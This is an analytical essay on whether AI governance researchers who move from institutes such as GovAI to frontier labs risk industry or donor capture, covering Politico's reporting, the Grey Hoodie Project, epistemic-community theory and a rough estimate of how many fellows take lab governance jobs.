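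A newer page, 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, tells lab employees that they have rare expertise and influence that may soon disappear. It gives three examples from OpenAI. Current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained some clarifications and commitments. Jade Leung went on to the UK's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former policy researcher, left and co-wrote *AI 2027*, an influential report. Leung and Kokotajlo are listed for what they did after leaving, so their examples support spending a few years in a lab more than making a career there.

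### The case for staying outside

Brundage left OpenAI partly because he could no longer publish on all the subjects he cared about. The company had become more prominent, so more people reviewed its work, and from more angles. He thought it was reasonable for a company to limit what its staff publish, and had helped write OpenAI's rules. He also left because he wanted to be less biased. He had tried to be impartial but was sure he hadn't entirely succeeded.

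Brundage thought that policymakers needed to act faster, but people often dismiss that message as hype when it comes from the industry. A researcher in a lab may therefore persuade fewer people than an outsider, despite knowing more. Business Insider reported that Brundage also mentioned a feeling within OpenAI that speaking up had "big costs" and that only some people could do it.

He still called OpenAI one of the places where most people could have the greatest impact, and thought the company needed some staff pushing for good policy positions. But he thought some policy research is better done elsewhere, and that this is true more often of policy research than of safety and security work.

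Other critics are less willing to divide the labour in this way because of the conditions of working at a lab. Employees usually receive part of their pay as equity, a share in the company's value, so a rule that hurts the company also hurts them. Pay often rises for those who stay, and some stay longer than they think they should. Confidentiality limits what employees can tell anyone, and they spend their days with colleagues who mostly believe in what the company is doing. Hiring governance researchers also makes the company look more responsible, while the public loses people who could have criticised it freely.

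Some of these pressures have been direct. According to 80,000 Hours, until May 2024 OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed. Carlsmith says that Anthropic also used to have secret agreements of this kind, and that this was bad. Both companies have dropped the practice.

Joe Rogero works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that opposes the race to build superhuman AI. In *Several promising software engineers have asked me* (2025), he argues that one more researcher is unlikely to improve a lab's chances of making superhuman AI safe, and that secrecy agreements may stop anyone from taking an important discovery elsewhere. He was writing for engineers, but his objections apply to governance staff too.

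Rogero also considers whether it's worth having someone inside a lab who could raise the alarm in a crisis. He is sympathetic to the idea but doubts it would work. He expects labs to reserve the most important information for senior staff, and to restrict it further as the stakes rise. An employee gets only one chance to raise the alarm, and needs clear evidence to do it. This objection is stronger against a junior hire than against someone like Dafoe.

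People also disagree about whether to advertise these jobs. Remmelt's *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* opposes lab safety jobs altogether. On its discussion page, Remmelt complained that 80,000 Hours sent readers straight from its job board to the labs without preparing them. The organisation replied that a lab job, even outside safety, could be the best next step for some readers.

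### The Grey Hoodie Project

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) makes the argument about industry influence from outside EA. It compares how tobacco companies once funded universities with how large technology companies fund them now. Its list of technology companies includes OpenAI and Google, which owns DeepMind.

In 1954, after a widely read magazine article on smoking and lung cancer, the tobacco companies placed a full-page statement in more than 400 newspapers. They promised to cooperate closely with the people protecting public health, and set up a body to pay for independent research. By 1986 it claimed to have spent over $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Much of the science was good. But lawyers usually chose the projects, and they turned down proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. They preferred basic cancer research, or studies that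 blamed something else, such as keeping birds as pets.

Abdalla and Abdalla conclude that tobacco companies' money made them look socially responsible, gave them influence over universities, let them affect what individual scientists studied, and won them sympathetic academics who could speak for them. The two researchers look for the same effects in technology funding, but they don't accuse technology companies of intending them. Lawsuits exposed the tobacco companies' internal documents, and nobody has comparable evidence about technology companies. The researchers argue that industry money distorts research whatever the donor intends.

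"The Grey Hoodie Project" examined the careers of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 33 who had published on the ethics of AI and whose funding could be identified, 19 (58%) had received grants or awards from large technology companies. Thirty-two had some financial tie to these companies, counting student funding, internships and previous jobs.

These figures show how much contact the professors had with industry, but not how it affected their work. Abdalla and Abdalla didn't compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote. Of the 83 AI professors whose funding they could identify, 48 had received company money, which is again 58%, so the companies weren't noticeably favouring people who wrote about ethics. Mohamed Abdalla also co-wrote the paper despite having been an intern at Google, one of the ties it counted.

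They admit that the comparison with tobacco companies is imperfect. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and it is harder to trace an injury to an algorithm than a death to smoking. Researchers also need access to systems that technology companies control, so even critics may have to deal with them. They chose the comparison partly for its emotional force, because academics who read early drafts couldn't see how funding might affect research.

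The comparison applies only partly to governance researchers. GovAI refuses company donations, and a researcher who joins a lab openly becomes its employee, so readers know to allow for that. The conflict of interest is harder to spot when a researcher still works at an institute but hopes for a lab job later. Abdalla and Abdalla want people who study technology's effects on society to be financially independent of the companies, and they favour cutting or sharply limiting ties over merely disclosing them. If institutes applied that rule to jobs as well as grants, they would have to stop treating a lab job as a normal next step for their staff.

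### Three kinds of capture

Critics call all this "capture", a word that originally described regulators. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Later writers added the idea of cultural capture, which requires no bribe or promise of a job. James Kwak, a legal scholar who studied the financial regulation that preceded the 2008 crisis, argued that regulators tend to adopt the views of people they identify with, look up to or know socially.

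In AI governance, the word can mean that individual researchers change their minds, that the whole field studies different questions, or that the labs gain political cover. Any of these could happen without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

Comparing what the same researcher said before, during and after a lab job would help show whether their views changed. The best questions to compare would be ones where the company has money at stake, such as whether governments should license powerful models. The case for capture would be stronger if people who joined moved towards their employer's position while similar people outside did not, and weaker if those who joined kept their views or moved in a direction that would cost the company money.

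Even good records would be hard to interpret. An employee who says nothing may disagree in private, and someone who changes their mind may have learned something true. Companies may also prefer to hire people who already agree with them. Carlsmith at least made his own case easy to check by publishing his views when he joined Anthropic, so anyone can compare his later statements with them. He wrote that the technology the company was building had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. He thought he would plausibly push harder than the company for some kinds of AI regulation, and that it might one day have to drop out of the race on its own.

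The field's research could shift even if nobody's opinions did, because researchers who want to work at a lab, or to keep its staff as collaborators, have a reason to choose questions that the lab wants answered. Abdalla and Abdalla give the example of a workshop Google researchers organised on federated learning, a way of training AI without collecting everyone's data in one place. The workshop concentrated on keeping data safe from attackers and paid less attention to privacy as a human right. Even if every paper there was correct, the workshop would still have neglected the broader question.

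In AI governance, the equivalent would be more papers on how companies should run their own safety frameworks, and fewer on legal liability, competition law or whether anyone should build these systems. A larger shift at institutes that send many people to labs than at otherwise similar centres would support the claim. If the shift were the same everywhere, new technology or new laws would be a more likely cause. GovAI advised labs on their safety frameworks in 2025, but it expected much of its 2026 work on the subject to cover how companies can comply with new laws in California, New York and the EU, so legislators are setting part of its agenda.

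Labs could gain political cover even if every researcher stayed honest and the field's agenda never changed. An honest and respected researcher would provide better cover than an obedient one. In a 1990 Mississippi cigarette lawsuit, jurors received a list of the universities and medical schools that the tobacco industry's research body had supported. The list made the industry look responsible, regardless of what the scientists at those institutions thought about smoking.

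Abdalla and Abdalla see something similar in the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook and other companies founded in 2016 to develop good practices. Its members include non-profits. The human rights organisation Access Now left after finding no sign that the partnership had changed the companies' attitudes.

If executives cited governance hires when arguing against binding rules, and officials then became less willing to regulate, that would be evidence that the hires give labs political cover. It would count against this view if officials ignored those arguments, or if the hires mainly helped to get binding rules passed. Public testimony can show what executives said, but it's much harder to establish why an official changed their mind.

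### If someone else would take the job anyway

People who take lab jobs sometimes say that if they didn't, somebody else would. 80,000 Hours considers this a weak excuse for harmful work. A job offer is some evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the runner-up. High salaries and fast hiring suggest the companies are short of talent, so an extra candidate probably means more work gets done. Ordinary morality also gives people a strong reason not to do harmful work themselves, even if it will happen without them.

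The argument also weakens the case for governance researchers joining labs. If the runner-up is another GovAI alumnus with the same views, the person who takes the job adds little. Their counterfactual effect, the difference their taking the job makes, is large only if the runner-up would have done it quite differently. That can happen, because labs also hire from other fields. OpenAI, for example, chose Ann O'Leary, who came from law and electoral politics, to run global policy.

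When a researcher leaves an institute for a lab, the public loses an independent critic only if the institute can't find an equally good replacement. GovAI received about 18,000 applications for roughly 80 fellowship places in 2025, up from 9,700 applications the year before. Even if only one applicant in a hundred were suitable, there would be more than enough to replace the junior researchers who leave. With that many applicants, it is also hard to argue that labs will go without junior governance staff unless a particular person joins.

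Experienced people are harder to replace, though not always. Dafoe, a founder of GovAI, told 80,000 Hours that it had done even better since he left, and gave much of the credit to his successor, Ben Garfinkel. If he's right, his departure hurt the institute less than one might expect.

### Replies from each side

People who join labs can acknowledge the pressures and try to limit them. Carlsmith agreed terms with Anthropic before he started. He needs approval to write about his work there, but can write freely about other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He keeps the communications staff informed about what he plans to write. He also plans to live so that he could comfortably leave or see his equity lose its value, and to stay in touch with people who think differently. If he can't write as much as he wants to, he will treat that as a strong reason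 to leave.

He has less to say to the objection that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry about AI safety. He accepts that he is making this worse, but thinks the job suits him well enough to justify it.

These precautions depend on Carlsmith's own judgment, which is what the critics expect the job to affect. Someone whose views have slowly moved towards their employer's may not feel that anything has gone wrong. One commenter on his post thought Carlsmith had written a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and said he had ignored the obvious alternative of working towards an international treaty that would restrain all the companies.

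Defenders of lab jobs can answer that outside critics know only what the companies choose to reveal, and that executives can easily ignore their proposals if they don't fit how the company works. Carlsmith adds that some ways of restraining AI development, such as sharing credible evidence that a model is dangerous, have to come from the labs.

But outsiders sometimes have access too. Dafoe was advising DeepMind's leaders before he joined. GovAI says it gets a growing number of requests for expert input, including from AI companies writing their safety and security policies. Brundage thinks enough information is already public to show that governments should act urgently. The need for access is therefore a better reason to take a lab job making daily decisions about particular models than one writing policy papers.

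The two sides also disagree about how much freedom lab leaders have. Dafoe's own academic work partly supports the critics. He told 80,000 Hours that new technology creates options that military and economic competition then forces people to take, because when one group gains an advantage by using a technology, the others must follow or lose ground. Effort in one direction can meet equal resistance from the system.

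If competition constrains the labs that tightly, even a wise adviser will change little, because a company that took costly advice would fall behind competitors that didn't. Dafoe answers that the pressure isn't equally strong everywhere, and people should look for places where their work will have a lasting effect. He thinks a crisis is one of the times when individuals matter most.

Carlsmith is more guarded. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do useful things that only a frontier lab can do, but he is wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing them at a serious cost to its business. A governance researcher who shares that doubt could still have good reasons to join a lab, since they could expect to improve its tests, safety policies and advice to governments. They would have much less reason to expect the lab to stop if doing so were expensive.

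## The charge that a funded network steers AI policy, and the reply

While critics of industry capture worry about how companies influence the researchers they hire, other critics think the influence starts with donors. They say a few wealthy people fund the institutes, help place like-minded staff in labs and governments, and so get rules that suit their own beliefs or the companies they favour.

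There is good evidence that the same few donors pay for much of the field, and that their money has put AI specialists into government offices. There is much weaker evidence that donors decide who gets a job at a lab, or that they profit from the rules they support.

### Politico's investigation

Brendan Bordelon, who covered technology lobbying for Politico, reported on the charge in a series that began in late 2023. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, he traced money from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, to the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon is a non-profit that places technology specialists as fellows in government offices and think tanks. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group. US law lets non-profits pay the salaries of people working in Congress and federal agencies, so an office can take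 on a specialist without paying for one.

By October 2023 there were more than a dozen of these AI fellows. The three senators leading work on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another senator, Richard Blumenthal, wanted to require companies to get a licence to work on advanced AI. His fellow had come to Congress straight from OpenAI.

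Bordelon also described larger grants to think tanks. RAND received $5.5 million for research on AI risk in April 2023 and $10 million for biosecurity in May, to spend at the discretion of its chief executive, Jason Matheny. Matheny had been CSET's founding director, and that September he joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. In April 2023, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott circulated a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and he asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND replied that the proposal wasn't final and that the organization's rules stop funders from influencing its conclusions.

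The network also had links to the labs. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and a senior Open Philanthropy grantmaker on AI governance sat on Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply with it. She also thought the focus on extinction would distract Congress from present harms such as bias and misinformation.

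Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the programme pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk and did not direct fellows to particular offices. However, Bordelon found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document stating that the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, though also that the programme valued ideological diversity. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, denied that money motivated anyone involved. He argued that rules for frontier models would cost the largest companies most, because smaller ones build less dangerous systems and would be exempt.

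Bordelon documented the fellows' access much better than their effect on policy. Several offices said that their fellows worked under supervision or had little to do with AI policy, and Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was working on licensing. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to adopt licensing, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". His opposition also makes it harder to argue that the network favours particular companies, at least if the fellows were supposed to win a licensing system for Anthropic.

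Bordelon's findings also concern placements in government. Labs choose and pay their own staff, and nobody has documented a similar scheme for placing people in them. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) alleges something close to one in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, but his case rests on a single technical researcher who was concerned about AI before he took his lab jobs. That earlier concern doesn't show that anyone sent him to the labs.

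### David Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025 Clark published an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature", 404 Media reported. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups, according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025).

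Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, The Decoder reported. In a statement the following week, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company should speak honestly about risks and benefits and work with anyone serious about getting AI right, according to Market Briefs. Both men were answering a charge about motive, and neither settled whether the state rules would help Anthropic against its competitors, which could be true even if the company sincerely believed in the rules.

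Levine argued in 2023 that a rule covering only the most capable models doesn't burden a small start-up today. It could still discourage the start-up from growing into a rival, because the start-up would face the full cost of compliance just as it caught up. Whether a rule protects the leading companies therefore depends on details such as the threshold at which it applies and how much compliance costs.

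In November 2025 Sacks claimed that Open Philanthropy's "propaganda money" had changed the American debate (Fortune, 2025). As evidence he cited polling in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in many other ways, including their press and politics, so the gap cannot show what effect the grants had. Open Philanthropy said it supported nonpartisan work to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits.

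The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) describes Sacks as an investor with extensive AI holdings who steered policy to the industry's benefit. An argument that discounts people's views because of their financial interests therefore applies to him too, though this doesn't make him wrong about Anthropic.

### The charge in 2026

By autumn 2026 several senior officials were attacking effective altruism by name. The US Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the movement of trying to force the military into submission. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Nolan and Forlini (2026) see these attacks as a way for opponents of regulation to discredit a much wider public concern about AI. They cite a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans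 thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

The sums in the accusations have also grown. *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report from the Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group, describes a donor class around Moskovitz and Anthropic that has spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. More than 85% of the headline figure has therefore not been spent. Much of the $5.9 billion probably had nothing to do with AI, since Coefficient Giving is also a large funder of global health and animal welfare.

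Journalists have made narrower versions of the claim. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) argues that organisations warning about AI are less independent of Anthropic than they appear. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), in the student publication Stanford Review, alleges that political committees, philanthropies and research non-profits ran a planned campaign to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown.

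Kevin Bass (2026) gave the most explicit account of the financial mechanism in a post on X. According to Bass, Moskovitz's foundation holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock and funds the groups that warn about AI and evaluate Anthropic's models. He argues that these groups will have more money if Anthropic grows, so they cannot afford to hurt it. Bass goes too far when he says that an evaluator is therefore "on Anthropic's payroll", because a foundation that owns shares in a company is still a separate body with its own staff and aims. But part of his account fits what Moskovitz told Bordelon in 2023, when he promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into his philanthropy. That was a good answer to the charge that he wanted to get richer, but it also means that the philanthropy's budget depends partly on Anthropic's success.

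Both sides now spend heavily on elections. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI safeguards and can keep its donors anonymous, according to Digital Journal. The other side has super PACs, political groups that can spend without limit, funded by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that these super PACs say safety groups promote rules favouring Anthropic. Sacks backs a separate group that planned to score legislators on their support for Trump's AI agenda, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

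Some criticism of the secrecy comes from inside the network. The publication Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, objects to Public First Action's undisclosed donors in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*.

Coefficient Giving declined to comment to the Inquirer in April, but its chief executive, Alexander Berger, answered critics in September. He said the effective altruism label "has a lot of baggage" but defended the aim behind it, The Next Web reported. He also responded to the complaint that such giving neglects the American institutions that made the donors rich, saying that Coefficient does fund domestic work but that other donors already serve the area comparatively well. This explains how Coefficient chooses causes but doesn't answer the worry that one funder has so much influence within a cause it has chosen.

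### How donor influence differs from industry capture

Under industry capture, a researcher who joins a company comes to share its views, while under donor influence, the researcher brings the donor's priorities into the company. Donor influence should therefore make a lab that hires from GovAI more cautious, perhaps at some cost to its business, whereas industry capture should make the former GovAI staff less critical of the lab.

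A funder and an employer can both influence the same person. For example, a GovAI fellow paid with Coefficient Giving's money might take a job on a lab's public policy team. The grant may explain why they work on catastrophic risk rather than copyright, and their shares in the company may be why, two years later, they oppose a rule that would delay its next model. A critic could be right about either influence but wrong to think it explains everything the person did.

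Employees don't always follow their employer's interests. Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that OpenAI workers sided with Anthropic, their company's main competitor, in their political donations. This is evidence against the simplest form of industry capture, though it covers workers across the company, not only its policy team, and doesn't show where they got their views.

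Anthropic's stock market listing may make the two charges harder to separate. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* names Coefficient Giving as one of the two most likely channels for the new AI fortunes. If it passes the founders' money to the institutes, some of the institutes' donors will also be part of the AI industry.

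From the opposite political direction, Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement is too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Sacks thinks much the same ties bring too much regulation, while Williams thinks they prevent the movement from stopping the technology.

### The reply that experts simply agree

Defenders of the field can reply that its members recommend similar things because they studied the same problem before others did. Very few people studied the governance of advanced AI before 2020, and most of them had read the same arguments and worked at the same places. When labs and governments suddenly needed specialists, they hired from that group.

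The order of events partly supports this reply. FHI was working on AI risk years before it received Open Philanthropy's large grants, so the donors cannot have originated the argument. They did decide how many people could be paid to work on it.

The political scientist Peter Haas, in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), developed a theory of such groups. He was trying to explain how governments came to cooperate on complicated matters such as the ozone layer, where officials often did not know which policy would serve their own interests. Often after a crisis or a shock, they turned to specialists, who explained the causes of the problem and narrowed down the options. Haas called a network of recognised experts of this kind an epistemic community if its members shared four things:

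- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem, and so about which policies would work
- standards for judging evidence in their field
- a common policy project, which they pursue because they think it will make people better off

Haas expected the experts in an epistemic community to win key posts in the bureaucracy, and thought their influence would last longer if they did. So Bordelon's finding that people from one network held many important posts is to be expected whether the network is an epistemic community or a lobbying operation.

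People at GovAI and on the labs' governance teams appear to share some values, above all the view that preventing an AI catastrophe deserves high priority. Few of them have described their moral views in public, so this is mostly an inference from the work they choose. The inference is safer for GovAI staff than for lab staff, who may also have joined for the pay or the interesting technology.

Both groups also share some causal beliefs. They generally think that competition pushes developers to take less care, and that tests can reveal some dangerous capabilities before a company releases a model. A safety framework makes little sense without the second belief. They disagree about other causal questions, such as how much freedom competition leaves a lab's leaders.

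Their standards of evidence fit the definition less clearly. Atmospheric scientists could measure ozone, but nobody can observe how often advanced AI causes a catastrophe, so governance researchers rely on theoretical models, expert surveys, forecasts and tests of existing systems. Luca Righetti's reviewers largely agreed with his estimate of epidemic risk, which suggests a shared way of reasoning. But lab staff can see internal test results that GovAI's researchers cannot check.

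Both groups work on safety frameworks and on ways for outsiders to check what labs do, which gives them a common policy project. GovAI, the governance teams and the frontier-risk teams could reasonably count as one epistemic community. A lab's public policy team fits the definition worst because its members speak for the company, which makes them look more like ordinary representatives of an interest.

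Many of these people are lawyers and political scientists, but they can still form an epistemic community. Cross (2013), in *Rethinking Epistemic Communities*, says that scholars often wrongly assume only scientists and technicians can. Haas was explicit, however, that the agreed knowledge these communities supply may turn out to be false. Haas (2001), in *Policy Knowledge*, calls a reputation for impartial expertise their main source of power, so suspicion about ties to donors and labs can reduce their influence even if their research is honest.

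### How the field recruits

Agreement among experts is good evidence only if they could have disagreed and stayed in the field. *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examines how people enter the field of AI safety. It covers online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and concludes that the people involved form an epistemic community. According to Princeton CITP, the university centre where the work began, members of this community are spread across industry, universities and policy organisations, which gives them a continuing say in debates about AI.

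The argument opens with a hypothetical undergraduate who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and then takes a job at a technology company to reduce AI risk. At each stage, people who find the case for AI risk unconvincing are likely to drop out. Suppose 1,000 students considered that case carefully and 900 rejected it. The remaining 100 might still become the field's experts, and a survey of them would find that nearly all agreed.

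The study drew on the community's own forums and writing and didn't follow the people who left, so it cannot measure how strong this effect is. It also covers AI safety as a whole, with no separate figures for governance staff. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises its main concerns as heavy reliance on trust and reputation, the risk of a monoculture and a small group's outsized influence on policy. Ahmed and her colleagues were not neutral observers. Their paper appeared in a special issue critical of the AI industry's power, which Tech Policy Press discussed with some of the contributors.

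People closer to the field report some of the same habits. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a new team says it's much easier to take on somebody he already knows than to vet a stranger. David Krueger, an AI professor, lists reasons safety researchers gave him for not publishing in the usual academic venues, including that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. These examples mostly involve technical researchers. GovAI's heavily oversubscribed fellowship is far more open than recruiting through friends, though people who doubt its premise are presumably less likely to apply.

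The community that advises on AI rules for the whole world also appears to have few members from outside North America and Europe. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, 25 of them in governance. About 91% were in those two regions, though the survey recruited mainly through one conference, so the figure partly reflects who could attend it.

It also matters who counts as an expert. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider the simple view that any research meant to reduce harm from AI is safety research, and argue that people in the field often talk as if it covered less than that. Raji, who studies the harms of AI systems, disagreed strongly with the network's priorities. If the field's boundaries leave out people like her, some of its consensus comes from excluding them.

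The concern extends well beyond people the donors fund. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) reports that several thousand AI researchers signed the Asilomar AI Principles, a 2017 statement on developing AI safely. Signing a broad statement does not commit anyone to licensing or any other specific rule, so the signatures are much stronger evidence of support for the field's general concern than for its policies.

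### Telling experts from an interest group

By Haas's test, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if new evidence undermined their beliefs about causes, whereas an interest group would carry on. His example was whaling, where whale biologists behaved differently from both the industry's managers and the environmental campaigners.

In AI governance, the test might involve biological weapons. Suppose a series of well-run trials found that the most capable models gave novices no useful help with dangerous pathogens. Experts who had supported strict safeguards because they feared such help should acknowledge the result and relax them. If they kept the same safeguards and found a new justification, they would look more like an interest group.

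But Haas also thought the ties within an epistemic community discourage members from giving up shared beliefs. Honest experts might therefore be slow to change their minds, particularly if their friends, grants and jobs all come from the same network. The test works better if people state in advance what would change their view. *Epistemic Norms* proposes a code that would help, under which researchers publish their materials and disclose attempts to find fault with their work, so that outsiders can challenge it.

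Agreement from people outside the network is useful evidence too. National security hawks tend to support export controls on AI chips, as effective altruists do, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The hawks' support makes it harder to dismiss that policy as one donor's project. The evidence would be stronger if people with no stake in the field examined the same test results as the labs' risk teams and reached the same conclusions.

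Changes of job and funding can help to separate the explanations. A researcher who leaves GovAI for a lab has a new employer but mostly the same public evidence. If their views on regulation soon move towards the company's, the new job is a likely cause, unless they have learned something new inside the company. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities and its grantees' recommendations followed without any new research, that would suggest the donor was leading them. It would be good evidence for the experts' side if grantees publicly opposed a policy their main funder supported and kept their grants.

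## How many people take this route

Nobody has published a count of the people who have moved from governance research institutes to frontier labs. The best evidence is GovAI's fellowship figures and a list of fellowship alumni that one person compiled in his own time. Together they suggest that the number is small, probably a few dozen at most, but they don't allow a more precise estimate.

### GovAI's own figures

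GovAI had 12 fellows in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 36 in 2024. Its annual report gives two different numbers for 2025. GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, writes in his opening note that 74 people took part in the full-time fellowship, but a later passage on training programmes gives the number as 81, a 125% increase, which matches growth from 36. GovAI doesn't explain the difference. Some fellows may have dropped out, or Garfinkel may have used an earlier count.

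Applications to GovAI have grown much faster than places. In 2023 it received 670 applications, and about one applicant in 28 got a place. In 2025 it received 18,000, and one in 222 did. GovAI noticed more mid- and late-career applicants in 2024. It planned to take about 100 fellows in 2026.

GovAI reports that about 60% of its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the rest are in graduate school, temporary posts or other fields, including technical AI safety. GovAI does not say how many people the percentage covers, but it can't include most of the 2025 fellows, who had finished less than a year before GovAI reported it. The 60% includes jobs at ministries, think tanks and companies, and GovAI publishes no separate figure for the labs.

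In its three most recent annual reports, GovAI named employers of its recent fellows 20 times. Five of those mentions were of the three labs (three of DeepMind, and one each of OpenAI and Anthropic). But each report names an employer only once, so ten fellows at the AI Security Institute would get the same single mention as one fellow at DeepMind. Training programmes also like to mention the most famous places their fellows go. The labs' share of fellows is therefore probably less than a quarter.

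Fellowship figures also exclude GovAI's permanent staff, who may be more likely to move to a lab. In its report on 2023 and early 2024, GovAI said that three core staff members had left, two of them for Anthropic. Three people are far too few to give a rate, but a count of fellows alone would omit both of those moves, as well as Allan Dafoe's.

### Christopher Clay's dataset

The only independent data come from Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a post on the EA Forum. Clay went through the profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes that could lead directly to a job in AI safety or governance. The largest group, 218 people, came from MATS, which mainly trains technical researchers. GovAI was second with 118.

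He found people through LinkedIn, so the list includes only those who mention their fellowship there, which he estimated was at most half of all alumni. People who leave the field, or whose new employer prefers them to keep a low profile, may be less likely to mention it, and nobody knows how much this distorts the results.

Judging by GovAI's numbers, Clay's coverage of GovAI fellows seems to have been better than that. The classes of 2022 to 2025 add up to 153 people, and 118 is 77% of 153. Either GovAI's fellows are unusually likely to list the programme, or some of the 118 were earlier fellows or had held another role at GovAI.

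Clay preliminarily found that about 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. He did the analysis quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement of what counted as AI safety, and asked readers to treat the result as a rough indication. His post didn't include a figure for the labs, but when a commenter asked for one, he said he had estimated 4.5%, or around 30 people, excluding anyone explicitly on a lab's safety team.

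That exclusion makes the figure hard to use here. Suppose three former fellows work at DeepMind. One trains models, another drafts the company's comments on a bill, and the third checks whether a new model has crossed a threshold in the safety framework. Only the second and third do governance work. Clay's 4.5% would include the first two but might exclude the third, because many people would call a frontier-risk team a safety team. The true share of fellows in lab governance jobs could therefore be higher or lower than 4.5%.

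The figure is also an average across all nine programmes, so GovAI's share could be quite different. MATS supplied a third of the people on the list, and its alumni have the technical skills that labs hire for most often.

Many fellows attend more than one programme, which makes it hard to say which one led to a lab job. Of the 118 people from GovAI, 24 had done at least one other fellowship, 15 of them before GovAI and 12 after (a few had done both). Someone who went from ERA, a similar programme, to GovAI and then to Anthropic would count as a success for both programmes. The overlap data are also untidy. Clay lists 12 alumni of the fellowship at IAPS, the AI policy think tank, and says that four of them did another fellowship, but he also counts nine links between IAPS and GovAI.

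### An estimate for GovAI's fellows

A rough estimate is still possible from three numbers: how many fellows there have been, what share of them work in AI governance, and what share of that group work on a public policy, governance or frontier-risk team at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic.

Multiplying the 2022 to 2025 total of 153 fellows by GovAI's 60% gives about 92 people in AI governance jobs of all kinds, assuming the 2025 fellows do as well as earlier ones. The number at the labs is lower, because some of these people went to governments or think tanks.

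The third number has to be a guess. The high guess is 25%, the labs' share of the employers that GovAI names. The low guess is 5%, or about five people, which assumes that each of the five mentions of a lab refers to one fellow. A middle value of 10% gives 153 × 0.60 × 0.10, or about nine people.

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the other two at their starting values.

| Assumption | Starting value | Range tried | Fellows in lab governance jobs |
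|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people trained | 153 | 146 to 195 | 9 to 12 |
| Share working in AI governance | 60% | 50% to 70% | 8 to 11 |
| Share of those on the relevant lab teams | 10% | 5% to 25% | 5 to 23 |

The disagreement over whether there were 74 or 81 fellows has little effect, since using 74 lowers the total to 146 and the answer still rounds to nine. The upper figure of 195 adds the research scholars, who spend a year at GovAI. GovAI reported 13 of them between the start of 2023 and early 2024, 14 in 2024 and 15 in 2025. Adding these up counts some people twice, so 195 is too high, but using it adds only three people to the answer.

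The labs' share matters far more, since raising it from 5% to 25% multiplies the estimate by five. The estimate ranges from four people with all three assumptions set low to 34 with all three set high.

Even four could be an overcount, because GovAI names its alumni's employers but not their teams, and at least one of its alumni at DeepMind, Jide Alaga, does technical research. The published figures are consistent with no fellow from these four years having taken a governance job at a lab, though that is very unlikely.

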